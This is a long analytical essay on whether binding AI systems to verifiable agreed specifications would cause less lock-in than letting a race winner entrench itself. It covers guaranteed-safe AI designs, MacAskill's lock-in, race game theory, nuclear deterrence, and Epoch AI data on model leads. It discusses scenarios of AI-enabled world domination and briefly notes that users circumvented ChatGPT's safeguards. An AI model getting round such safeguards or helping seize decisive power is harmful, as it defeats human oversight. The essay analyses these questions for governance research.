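# Whether refusing to bind AI systems by agreement leads to worse lock-in by the winner of an AI race

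## Binding, lock-in and the argument from the race

Several AI researchers want developers or governments to agree on what advanced AI systems may do, write the agreement in a form that a machine can check, and build the systems so that they cannot violate it. Critics object that if nobody can evade the agreement, nobody may be able to change it either, and the people who signed it will then have decided for everyone who comes later. Defenders reply that the agreement should be compared with what would happen without it. They argue that companies and states would go on racing to build more capable AI, one of them would win, and the winner's rules would be harder to undo than any treaty.

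In this dispute, *binding* means making AI systems subject to an agreed specification that no single party can switch off. *The bargain* is the agreement negotiated between developers or between states that sets out the specification and how the parties will enforce it. How rigid a bargain would be depends a good deal on what a specification is and how it affects a working system.

### How a specification constrains a system

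A rule can restrain an AI system only if someone can tell, before the system acts, whether the act would break the rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that would make this possible. It criticises developers' current reliance on tests, which can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its precautions within a day.

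A guaranteed-safe system has three parts besides the AI, which can remain a black box. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including how unsure the modellers are about it. It is needed because few rules worth having concern outputs alone. Whether a motor command or a paragraph of advice hurts someone depends on what happens next. The safety specification is a precise, machine-checkable statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI, or a particular output, satisfies the specification if the world model is right, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

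One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook" of prioritised rules, so that avoiding a pedestrian can outrank staying in lane. The world model covers the car's components, other road users, the weather and the time of day. Neural networks handle perception and planning. While the car drives, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they are about to fail, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller core specification. A simpler safeguard based on the same principle is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, whether a person or an AI sends the order.

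The strongest certificate is a proof short enough for a person to read, a weaker one is a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure, and the weakest is a set of test results. Even a proof depends on the world model being right. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers n steps, the system keeps to the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. That lower bound is about 37 per cent when ε is one in ten thousand and n is ten thousand. The guarantee therefore weakens over a long run unless somebody keeps correcting the world model, and whoever does this has considerable power over what the specification permits in practice, even if its wording never changes.

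Dalrymple and colleagues' approach to AI safety raises political problems as well as engineering ones. Their definition of a guaranteed-safe system requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", meaning how much harm of what kind a society will tolerate. Engineers cannot derive these criteria, and Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to settle them. They also concede that solving the technical problem is not enough if the solution is not in use everywhere. A proof that one laboratory's system is safe does not show that a rival's is. Binding therefore needs compliance checking as well as formal verification. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets its specification, while compliance checking uses inspectors and hardware monitors to find out whether each party keeps the agreement, and success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

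The British state funded this design and has since changed course. Dalrymple launched *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One of its aims was to run AI in physical settings behind an interface with quantitative guarantees, as a safer alternative to general-purpose chat. Frontier AI then advanced faster than the programme had projected. By ARIA's account, this falsified the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk, dual-use AI from becoming openly available. ARIA cancelled the planned second round of physical applications. The programme's updated thesis, from May 2026, focuses on open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, and on applying those tools to cybersecurity, where eight new projects share £22m. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises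 it.

ARIA says it believes in the original vision as strongly as before, and better proof tools would help anyone who wanted to bind AI systems later. But ARIA's stated reason for the change poses a problem for binding, because a gate constrains people only if they cannot get the same capability without passing through it.

### Lock-in, entrenchment and what can persist

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs in which some feature of the world will very probably persist for a very long time. The feature can be good or bad. Human extinction would be a lock-in, and so would a ban on slavery that no future government could repeal. Having already lasted a long time is not enough, so a dynasty four centuries old is not a lock-in if one bad decade could end it.

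*Entrenchment* is how hard an arrangement is to change. It comes in degrees, and lock-in is the extreme. A constitution that needs a two-thirds vote to amend is more entrenched than an ordinary statute, but nobody would expect it to last a million years. Much of the dispute over binding is about how entrenched an agreement would be, since almost any enforceable agreement is entrenched to some degree.

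The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) did much to spread the vocabulary, uses a narrower notion of lock-in. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, gives his definition of *value lock-in* as an event after which one value system, or one set of them, persists for an extremely long time. The review's examples include a world government and a dominant artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task) executing a fixed set of rules. An opponent of binding could describe a binding specification in much the same way as the second example, which is one reason people who share MacAskill's worry can disagree about whether to bind AI systems.

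At least three kinds of thing can persist in this way, and an argument about one of them often fails for the others.

Values are what the arrangement promotes or forbids. Rulers are the people or bodies with the power to decide. Procedures are the ways of making and revising decisions. One of these often changes while another lasts. A royal house may keep the throne after converting to a new religion, which changes the values but not the rulers. A parliament's members may change at every election while its rules of debate stay the same for centuries.

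A safety specification can entrench all three, to very different degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications from 0 to 7. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, such as the DNA synthesiser's rule. Level 7 is a specification that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Freezing the synthesiser's rule for ever would restrict future generations' moral freedom very little, but freezing a level 7 specification would bind them to our ethics, including our mistakes.

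Even a narrow specification can lock in who holds power. Suppose two governments bind every powerful AI system to a very narrow specification that can change only if both consent. The values that persist are modest, but the rulers may persist indefinitely, because those two governments hold a veto that nobody else can acquire. This danger comes from the *amendment rule*, which sets whose consent is needed to change the specification. Narrowing the specification therefore answers the complaint that binding would freeze today's morality, but not the complaint that it would freeze today's distribution of power.

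Lock-in also does not require a ruler. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that MacAskill conflates two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and suppresses every deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, but decentralised competition in a stable universe continues until the fittest values are the most common. Most writing about AI races concerns takeover. If the second process is real, a world in which nobody wins the race could still become locked into values that nobody chose.

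### The objection and the reply

The objection to binding is that a specification no party can switch off will reflect the interests and moral errors of whoever negotiated it, and that the mechanisms that stop cheating will also stop reform. On this view, people should leave AI unbound until they know more.

Parties to an early agreement might take hugely consequential decisions before they were wise enough. This is a serious worry, and some who favour early agreements share it. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats it as the main case against such agreements. One of its illustrations is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, in the middle of hyperinflation and with no experience of equity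 markets, voluntarily sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with the wealth.

The counterargument has five premises.

1. If nobody binds them, rivals keep racing to build more capable AI.
2. The race leaves one developer or state dominant over the rest.
3. The winner can make its rule last, and would choose to.
4. Rivals can reach a bargain, and start to enforce it, before anyone has won.
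5. The bargain stays easier to change than the winner's rule would be.

The conclusion is that refusing to bind AI leads to worse entrenchment than binding it. The *race winner* is whichever developer or state first gains AI capable enough to dominate its rivals. Writers often state premise 2 in terms of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined.

The argument from the race changes the baseline for judging a binding agreement. The objection to binding compares a bound world with an open future in which people keep experimenting and arguing and can still correct their mistakes. Defenders of the counterargument can grant that almost any binding agreement looks bad by that comparison. They reply that refusing to sign would probably lead to a race rather than to that open future.

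Let *b* be the chance that the bargain turns into lock-in, and *q* the chance that an unbound race ends in lock-in by its winner. The objection gives good reasons to think that *b* is greater than zero, but this doesn't refute the counterargument, which requires only that *b* be smaller than *q*.

But the counterargument also has a weakness, because *q* is the product of the chance that rivals keep racing, the chance that such a race leaves one side dominant, and the chance that the dominant side then entrenches itself. If each of these is 80 per cent, *q* is about 51 per cent. If each is 50 per cent, *q* is 12.5 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a forecast can be more likely wrong than right even when each of its three premises sounds plausible.

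The premises also differ in what follows if they fail. If no side ends up dominant, the future stays more or less open, and the objection regains most of its force. If rivals cannot reach a bargain in time, the objection gains nothing, because binding is no longer possible and the parties are back in the race, perhaps with some months lost. If the bargain turns out to be as hard to change as a winner's rule, entrenchment gives no reason to prefer either, and people will have to choose on other grounds, such as which has better content.

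The severity of lock-in matters as well as its probability. A winner that entrenches itself fixes who rules and, in all likelihood, the values and procedures too, whereas a bargain might fix only a procedure and a short list of prohibitions. Someone who thinks *b* and *q* are equal could therefore still prefer the bargain, provided that its amendment rule did not make the signatories permanent rulers.

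### Where the argument comes from

*Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a mathematical paper on how one AI system might serve several owners, considers two nations deciding whether to deploy a powerful system together. If they cannot agree on the policy that a jointly owned system should follow, each may prefer to build its own, and the resulting race leaves each less time to make its system safe. The paper's first author says that preventing this was the main motivation for the work. The scenario supports premise 1, at least as a possibility, but the harm it describes is unsafe AI on all sides, and it does not include a winner who imposes rules.

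The claim about permanence comes from MacAskill. He compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools, and his first recommendation is to keep it hot. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reads MacAskill's book as arguing that we ought not to impose our judgments on later generations, who may disagree with us and will probably have greater insight. On that reading, MacAskill seems likely to oppose binding.

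But he also describes what he calls the lock-in paradox. People may have to lock in certain institutions to keep the future open, because otherwise somebody will bring about a much fuller lock-in. This has the same structure as Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, in which a tolerant society has to refuse tolerance to those who would abolish it. Similarly, a constitution that forbids the abolition of elections takes one option away from voters to preserve all the others.

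*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), an otherwise critical essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes a passage where MacAskill compares one kind of lock-in with another, rather than with no lock-in. He writes that the values guiding the future could be parochial and unreflective, or they could be open-minded and leave room for moral exploration. He concludes that "if lock-in is going to occur either way", people should work for the second kind. That conclusion assumes lock-in will happen, so a reader who doubts this has no reason yet to push for any version of it.

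The paradox also justifies less than defenders of binding may want, because it supports entrenching only arrangements that keep inquiry and revision going. A specification whose only rule was "no system may disable the procedure for revising this specification" would plainly qualify. A long list of approved and forbidden uses of AI would qualify only if someone could show that each entry protected people's ability to change their minds. Anyone who cites MacAskill in favour of a particular bargain needs to show this about its terms.

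The *rival AI deployment problem*, a thought experiment from 2022, took the argument from philosophy to strategy. An actor, most naturally a government, has highly convincing evidence of a more than 75 per cent chance that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It fears for its own values or interests if that happens. It can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercion.

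Acquiescence avoids a fight, but it leaves the rival to deploy alone, with whatever safety precautions and values it has, and the rival may lock those values in. Historically, great powers have also tended not to acquiesce. The political scientist Graham Allison counted sixteen cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. But the Soviet leadership accepted the dissolution of its own state, Britain gave way to American leadership, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building the atomic bomb.

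Coercion is attractive because one actor can do it alone. It could start with sanctions, including cutting the rival off from computing power, then move to sabotage and finally to strikes on data centres. But sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined state without stopping it. The American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme destroyed a significant share of the country's centrifuges and set the programme back, but did not end it. Each step also risks escalation that neither side intended.

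An agreement's two main clauses would bar anyone from deploying a system until there is proof that it does what its makers intend, and set out which uses and goals are acceptable. The parties could easily agree to allow drug discovery and exclude ideological conquest, but many uses in between would be disputed, such as research in fundamental physics that could yield new weapons. The original proposal calls this partial settlement a "short reflection" and makes it explicitly provisional. The longer moral inquiry that MacAskill and others hope for would follow after deployment.

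Agreement comes out as the least bad option by elimination, because acquiescence is unlikely and coercion could be catastrophic. This reasoning is weaker than it looks. The fact that great powers seldom acquiesce does not show that acquiescence would turn out worse. Agreement also has its own defect, the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. Shared controls over computing hardware, with each state holding a key that can halt the other's system, might help. The proposal leaves open whether they would help enough.

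The thought experiment also assumes much of what the race argument has to prove. It describes a single system that arrives abruptly, under a state's control, with rivals who know how close it is. These assumptions sharpen the choice, but they also make a dominant winner likely from the start. The thought experiment can therefore illustrate premise 2 but cannot support it.

Forethought adds an arithmetical reason for acting early. Suppose two great powers each hold 10 units of resources, and whichever gains a decisive strategic advantage will end up with 10,000 while the other falls to 1. Suppose too that each cares about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. For a power with probability *p* of winning, the gamble is then worth as much as a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units. At even odds, that is 100 units. An agreement to split the total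 evenly would give each side 5,000, fifty times as much.

As the odds shift, the stronger side still prefers an even split until its chance of winning, *p*, reaches roughly 0.92, where 10^(4*p*) passes 5,000. Beyond that point it will want more than half, and the joint gain from any deal shrinks towards nothing as its victory becomes certain. Waiting until we know more therefore reduces the uncertainty that the bargain depends on.

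The result depends heavily on the assumption about orders of magnitude. A government that valued every unit equally would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units, so it would have no reason to sign an agreement for 5,000. The example also assumes that somebody will gain a decisive advantage and that both sides agree on the odds. It shows that a mutually attractive bargain can exist, which is one part of premise 4. Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether anyone could enforce such a bargain, though more hopeful than not.

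### Which premise each critic denies

Premise 1, that unbound rivals keep racing, can hold even when advanced AI might ruin its own maker. One reason to doubt this is self-interest, since the standard economic theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that competitors in research and development will hold back when the technology is volatile and the outcome unclear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a model in which they do not. Let L be the payoff from leading and F the payoff from following. A player who considers only whether the project is worthwhile goes ahead when L is above zero, while a player in a race goes ahead when L is above F. If leading is worth −10 and following −20, both players rush towards an outcome that both expect to be a loss. The paper calls this zone the "suicide region".

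The paper adds that the United States and China are accelerating, whereas under the standard theory they would wait. This fits the model, but it would also fit if both governments simply expected to profit, so it does not establish that either country is in the suicide region. The model helps defenders of binding by supporting premise 1, but it also implies that voluntary pauses will probably fail, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Only an agreement enforced strongly enough to change the value of leading would make a difference.

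Some people dispute premise 2, that one side comes out dominant. They expect a *plural outcome*, in which the race ends with several powers and none can dominate the rest. Some of them also think rivalry is good. MacAskill's favourite example of an open age is the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) points out that historians also know this age as the Warring States period, and argues that the absence of an empire is good for the diversity of values. On this view, an unbound contest between powers may protect against lock-in, and a joint agreement among the great powers is the closest available option to an empire. Schliesser thinks institutions can sustain pluralism without permanent war, and he faults MacAskill for showing so little interest in them.

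Schliesser is also sceptical about premise 3, that a winner could make its rule last. MacAskill treats technology as what locks values in, but Schliesser answers that no technology is homogenising by nature. Writing allowed some ideas to survive for thousands of years, and it also greatly increased the number of ideas. It is doubtful that AI would have the same effect, since an AI system might be able to enforce a set of ideas, which writing cannot do. Schliesser's evidence supports the race argument on the other half of the premise, that a winner would *want* to entrench itself, because he notes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting value lock-in are effects of conquest.

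Premise 4, that a bargain is possible in time, faces two objections. Scholars of international politics doubt that a bargain could be enforced. No authority stands above the great powers, and lost reputation and sanctions would not deter a power that believed it could take nearly everything by defecting. Computer scientists may doubt that the rules could be specified. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and has disputed edge cases, and that measurable proxies for it tend to diverge from actual harm once a capable system optimises against them. A narrow rule for a laboratory machine is feasible, but a rule that stops a general-purpose system from ever giving harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world or a reliable way to read the system's beliefs.

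The only premise left for the original objectors to deny is premise 5, that the bargain would be easier to change than the winner's rule. They can deny it and still accept the whole story about the race. A paper that MacAskill cites supports them. He cites it for the claim that an AI-enabled institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years. Schliesser points out that, according to the paper, this holds if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set the institution up and give it the means to defend itself. He finds this utopian and concludes that the danger of lock-in is overdrawn. But if the powers could agree, then on the paper's account their agreement is what would make a very long lock-in possible.

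Defenders of the bargain usually answer by proposing expiry dates and scheduled reviews. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. Forethought likes this approach but warns that parties who know a deal is about to lapse may start racing again to be in a stronger position when talks reopen.

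One criticism disputes none of the five premises. Schliesser complains that MacAskill and the movement around him have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anybody's consent, and *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* adds that the needs and views of people now alive hardly count in MacAskill's scheme. Much the same objection applies to binding. Even if two governments, or half a dozen companies, negotiated the least entrenched arrangement available to them, several billion people would live under a specification they had not been consulted on.

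## Whether a race would leave one side dominant

Premise 2 of the argument from the race requires the winner to have a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set the usual standard in 2014, meant by this a lead big enough for "complete world domination", which is far more than a large market share. A company could come first in the race by building the best AI system in the world and still be unable to make its competitors, let alone their governments, do what it wants.

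### From a small lead to a large one

People who expect a winner think a small lead would grow into an advantage of that size. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and sets out its steps. At some point AI systems take over most or all of the work of AI research, so the supply of human experts no longer limits progress. Whoever has the better AI then improves it faster, and the gap widens. The leader also uses its AI for cyberattacks, drone swarms, missile defences and automated factories that mass-produce weapons. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, or threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes.

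The argument that a race would leave one side dominant depends on the gap between rivals widening. Suppose two rivals start level, and one improves its AI by 150 per cent a year while the other improves its AI by 100 per cent. The faster one multiplies its capability by 2.5 every year and the slower one by 2, so the ratio between them is slightly below 2 after three years and about 9 after ten, or (2.5/2)^10. A modest difference in growth rates produces a large gap only if it lasts. If the slower rival matches the faster one's rate after three years, the ratio stays at about 2.

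The dominance doctrine therefore needs a reason why being ahead would keep making a developer faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives one for national economies. Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI could do all cognitive and physical work, a country could use its extra output to add AI workers, which would produce still more output. A bigger economy would then grow at a faster rate. Forethought describes this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant.

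For example, if the leader starts at size 1, the follower starts at 0.8, and k is 0.1, they at first grow at 10 and 8 per cent a year. The leader is 1.25 times as large as the follower at the start, 3.5 times as large after nine years, and 26 times as large after 9.9 years. At ten years the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so it can describe only the period before shortages of energy or materials slow growth. Forethought thinks that an economy at the limits of technology might double in weeks. It also notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

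Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow the rest of the world alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest this way. Forethought finds that plausible for a country that led in AI, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of the total.

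The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output between them. But if a bloc with 51 per cent can outgrow the other 49, members holding 26 of those 51 points could later outgrow the members holding the other 25. Members who foresee this have a reason not to start. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or credible commitments might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could forbid a breakaway. The reply about commitments counts against the race argument, because a bloc that could bind its own members permanently would have solved much of the problem that supposedly prevents rivals from reaching a bargain.

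### What a lead of a few months is worth

Economic dominance of this kind would probably take years, but many advocates of racing have a quicker kind of dominance in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* did much to popularise the race, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI research sped up enough. Whether he is right depends on how much progress the leader could make in those months.

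If two rivals follow the same path, each doubling its capability every T months, and one trails by L months, the leader is always 2^(L/T) times as capable. The follower stays L months behind, but the resulting gap in capability is trivial if doubling takes much longer than L months and enormous if it takes much less.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a seven-week lead | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
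|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| One month | 3 times | 64 times |
| One week | 128 times | 67 million times |

Capability has no natural unit, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the result is. On these figures, the follower reaches any given level of capability, and gets the same weapons, seven weeks or six months after the leader. To gain lasting dominance, the leader would have to use that interval to do something its rival cannot undo, such as disabling the rival's data centres.

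*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal about five years of ordinary progress. Equipment five years newer than the enemy's gives armed forces an edge, but hardly enough to take over the world. At a hundred times the ordinary speed, six months would equal fifty years, roughly the gap between the air forces of 1941 and those of the 1991 Gulf War. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that the paper also cites, more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, though this is an informed guess about a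 situation nobody has been in.

Speeds like these would require AI to accelerate its own development, and automating the research might not be enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs become its later inputs. AI has long had such loops, as arguably have most technologies. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI systems speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

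Fully automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. Suppose AI does all the research, the pace of research rises in proportion to AI capability, and the first doubling of capability takes twelve months. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress accelerates. If each doubling needs three times as much, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven. Progress then slows even though no human researchers are holding it back, and a lead of a few months stays small.

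### Whether rivals could keep up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe AI development as a long series of capability levels. They think it more plausible that a developer would need a lead of many levels to gain power over its competitors, for example by being at level 30 while they were still at level 15, than that one particular step would be enough, as advocates of racing seem to assume. The leader would then have to stay far ahead while it built up its advantage, even as its rivals, who would not have to repeat its work, did everything they could to close the gap.

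The easiest way for a trailing developer to close the gap is to imitate the leader. It can see what has worked, and often how, without having to discover it first. Forethought points out that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, even the published graph relating performance to computing time made it much easier for others to build similar systems. A competitor can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one that it pays to use over the internet. Rivals can also buy the leader's chips and robots and take them apart.

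A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to stop most of its technology from spreading abroad, against the interests of its own companies. Suppose American firms develop AI that can do any intellectual work. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so these firms will compete to sell it to, for instance, German manufacturers, who will use it to build advanced robots in Germany. Banning such sales would cost the American firms a great deal of revenue and might lead customers to buy from Chinese competitors instead. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. It thinks this would most likely be done by a coalition of the United States and its allies extending the current export controls on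 AI chips, and that a small group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt it.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* objects that leaks and espionage happen at human speed, so if the leader progresses a hundred times faster than normal, ideas will not leak a hundred times faster to compensate. This is a good objection about gradual imitation, but it is less convincing about the theft of a finished model, because a thief who copies the model's parameters, or *weights*, gets all the progress up to that day at once.

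Such theft is a realistic prospect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose top level means withstanding a determined operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and no fix would raise them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. Werner (2024) went further in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, arguing that a private company might never be able to rule out the theft of its weights, even with the American government's help. But a stolen model is much less useful to a thief with few chips. If the leader can run a million copies as AI researchers and the thief only ten thousand, the leader will soon pull ahead. Espionage therefore protects large states with plenty of computing power better than it protects anyone else.

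A rival that cannot catch up may try to hold the leader back. A state that believes it is about to lose its independence has strong reasons to sabotage the leader's data centres or even fire missiles at them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rightly count this among the obstacles to a decisive advantage, but an outcome in which power stays divided because the losing states attack the leader is still dangerous.

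### Turning software into force

The United States and China, the most likely winners of an AI race, both have nuclear weapons. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI is unlikely to remove the protection these weapons give. Nuclear weapons transformed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made the American economy many times larger, nuclear weapons would remain an obstacle to invasion.

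To remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously, and nobody could rehearse it. If there were 200 targets and each attack had an independent 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying all 200 would be about 13 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.97 per cent against each target. Decoys would lower the chance of success further.

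A cyberattack on an opponent's command system is a harder case, because it might disable everything at once, so the individual chances would no longer be independent. Fearon answers that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also separate their nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now, and use printed tables of random codes for the messages they must still send by radio.

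He thinks missile defence faces even worse problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

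Fearon also stresses that turning new designs into usable weapons is slow. If an AI system designs a brilliant drone swarm, people still have to build factories, reorganise production and train units to use the drones, and many of them will disagree about how. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that supports this view. The history of earlier general-purpose technologies gives little reason to expect AI to lead quickly to military dominance, and military strength still depends heavily on having large numbers of the right weapons. Automated factories would weaken this argument, but people would have to build those first.

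Fearon concedes that early users of AI on the battlefield might seize limited territory, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. He also grants that a state that could clear every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's might gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while, and that none of his countermeasures would help if AI could control minds on a large scale.

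Rendall and colleagues think he dismisses superintelligence too easily. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that we cannot yet conceive of, and they reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People could hardly imagine viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They compare humans speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives premise 2 little support. If we cannot know what superintelligence could do, we also cannot know that it would defeat deterrence, particularly when the defender has advanced AI too.

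Fearon's argument has a more serious gap for this question. Nuclear weapons protect a state from conquest, but not from becoming economically irrelevant. If one bloc peacefully came to produce 99 per cent of the world's goods, its rivals' warheads would still deter an invasion, but it would no longer need to invade. The rivals could threaten to use their warheads to stop it from pulling ahead, but such a threat is hard to make credible against a bloc that is merely growing. Most countries also have no nuclear deterrent, so a race with no single winner could still leave a few powers in command of everyone else.

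Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence, and they will act on what they believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show how belief in a winner keeps a race going. On the view they oppose, each side gets 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from racing alone, 2 from racing together, and 0 from holding back while the other races. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Once they allow for the dangers of a race and for doubts about a decisive advantage, racing together falls to 1 and racing alone to 3. A government then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

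The numbers only rank the outcomes, but they show that premise 1, that unbound rivals keep racing, partly depends on premise 2. If governments came to doubt that anyone could win, they would have less reason to race, and lock-in by a winner would become less likely because both premises would be weaker. If they wrongly keep believing that someone can win, they may race anyway and suffer the harms of racing without any of them becoming dominant.

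### What measurements of the lead show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has counted how often the top-scoring model changes. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest of any model since GPT-4, at just over three months.

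Leads in AI have shortened, whereas we would expect them to lengthen if they already compounded. Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. The shortening of leads does not yet refute that prediction, which concerns the models that come next, but it does not suggest that anyone has begun to pull away.

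The count is also an imperfect measure of rivalry, because a company that releases models more often shortens its own models' stays at the top even if no competitor gets closer. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models includes such cases, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook the company's own o1-mini. Some of the gaps are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from o1 with 144.6 points to 142.7, but the 90 per cent intervals overlap. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap equals about seven weeks of progress.

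Open models, whose weights anyone can download, also indicate how fast capabilities spread. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch estimates that open models in general trail it by about four months. At today's pace, a four-month lead would not allow anyone to dominate the world. Supporters of the dominance doctrine can still accept all these figures, because if progress were a hundred times faster, a four-month lead would equal over thirty years of progress at today's pace.

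A sign that progress is starting to accelerate by itself would be more revealing. Rendall and colleagues think this may be in its early stages, because AI coding agents now contribute so much to AI engineering. Yet Epoch finds that frontier models' scores on an index of tests have risen in a straight line since September 2024, after a jump in pace when reasoning models arrived. This is consistent with a feedback loop that does not sustain its own acceleration. It is weak evidence, though, because a steady rise in scores need not mean steady progress in the underlying capability, and because developers kept adding chips and staff throughout.

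Public scores can also understate a lead, since a developer may use a model privately before releasing it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities autonomously, and partner organisations used it to find and fix bugs before the public had access. In June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. For a time, a few organisations probably knew much more than anyone else about the weaknesses in everyone's software. They used this knowledge to make repairs, but an aggressor could have used it to do real damage in the same weeks. That risk falls as flaws are disclosed and patched, because attackers can no longer exploit them.

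On present evidence, premise 2 depends on an acceleration in AI progress that nobody has yet observed. If progress continues at roughly its current pace, rivals will probably stay close enough to prevent anyone from dominating. If AI research starts to speed itself up, today's small leads could matter a great deal, and measurements taken beforehand would have given little warning.

### A state, a company or nobody

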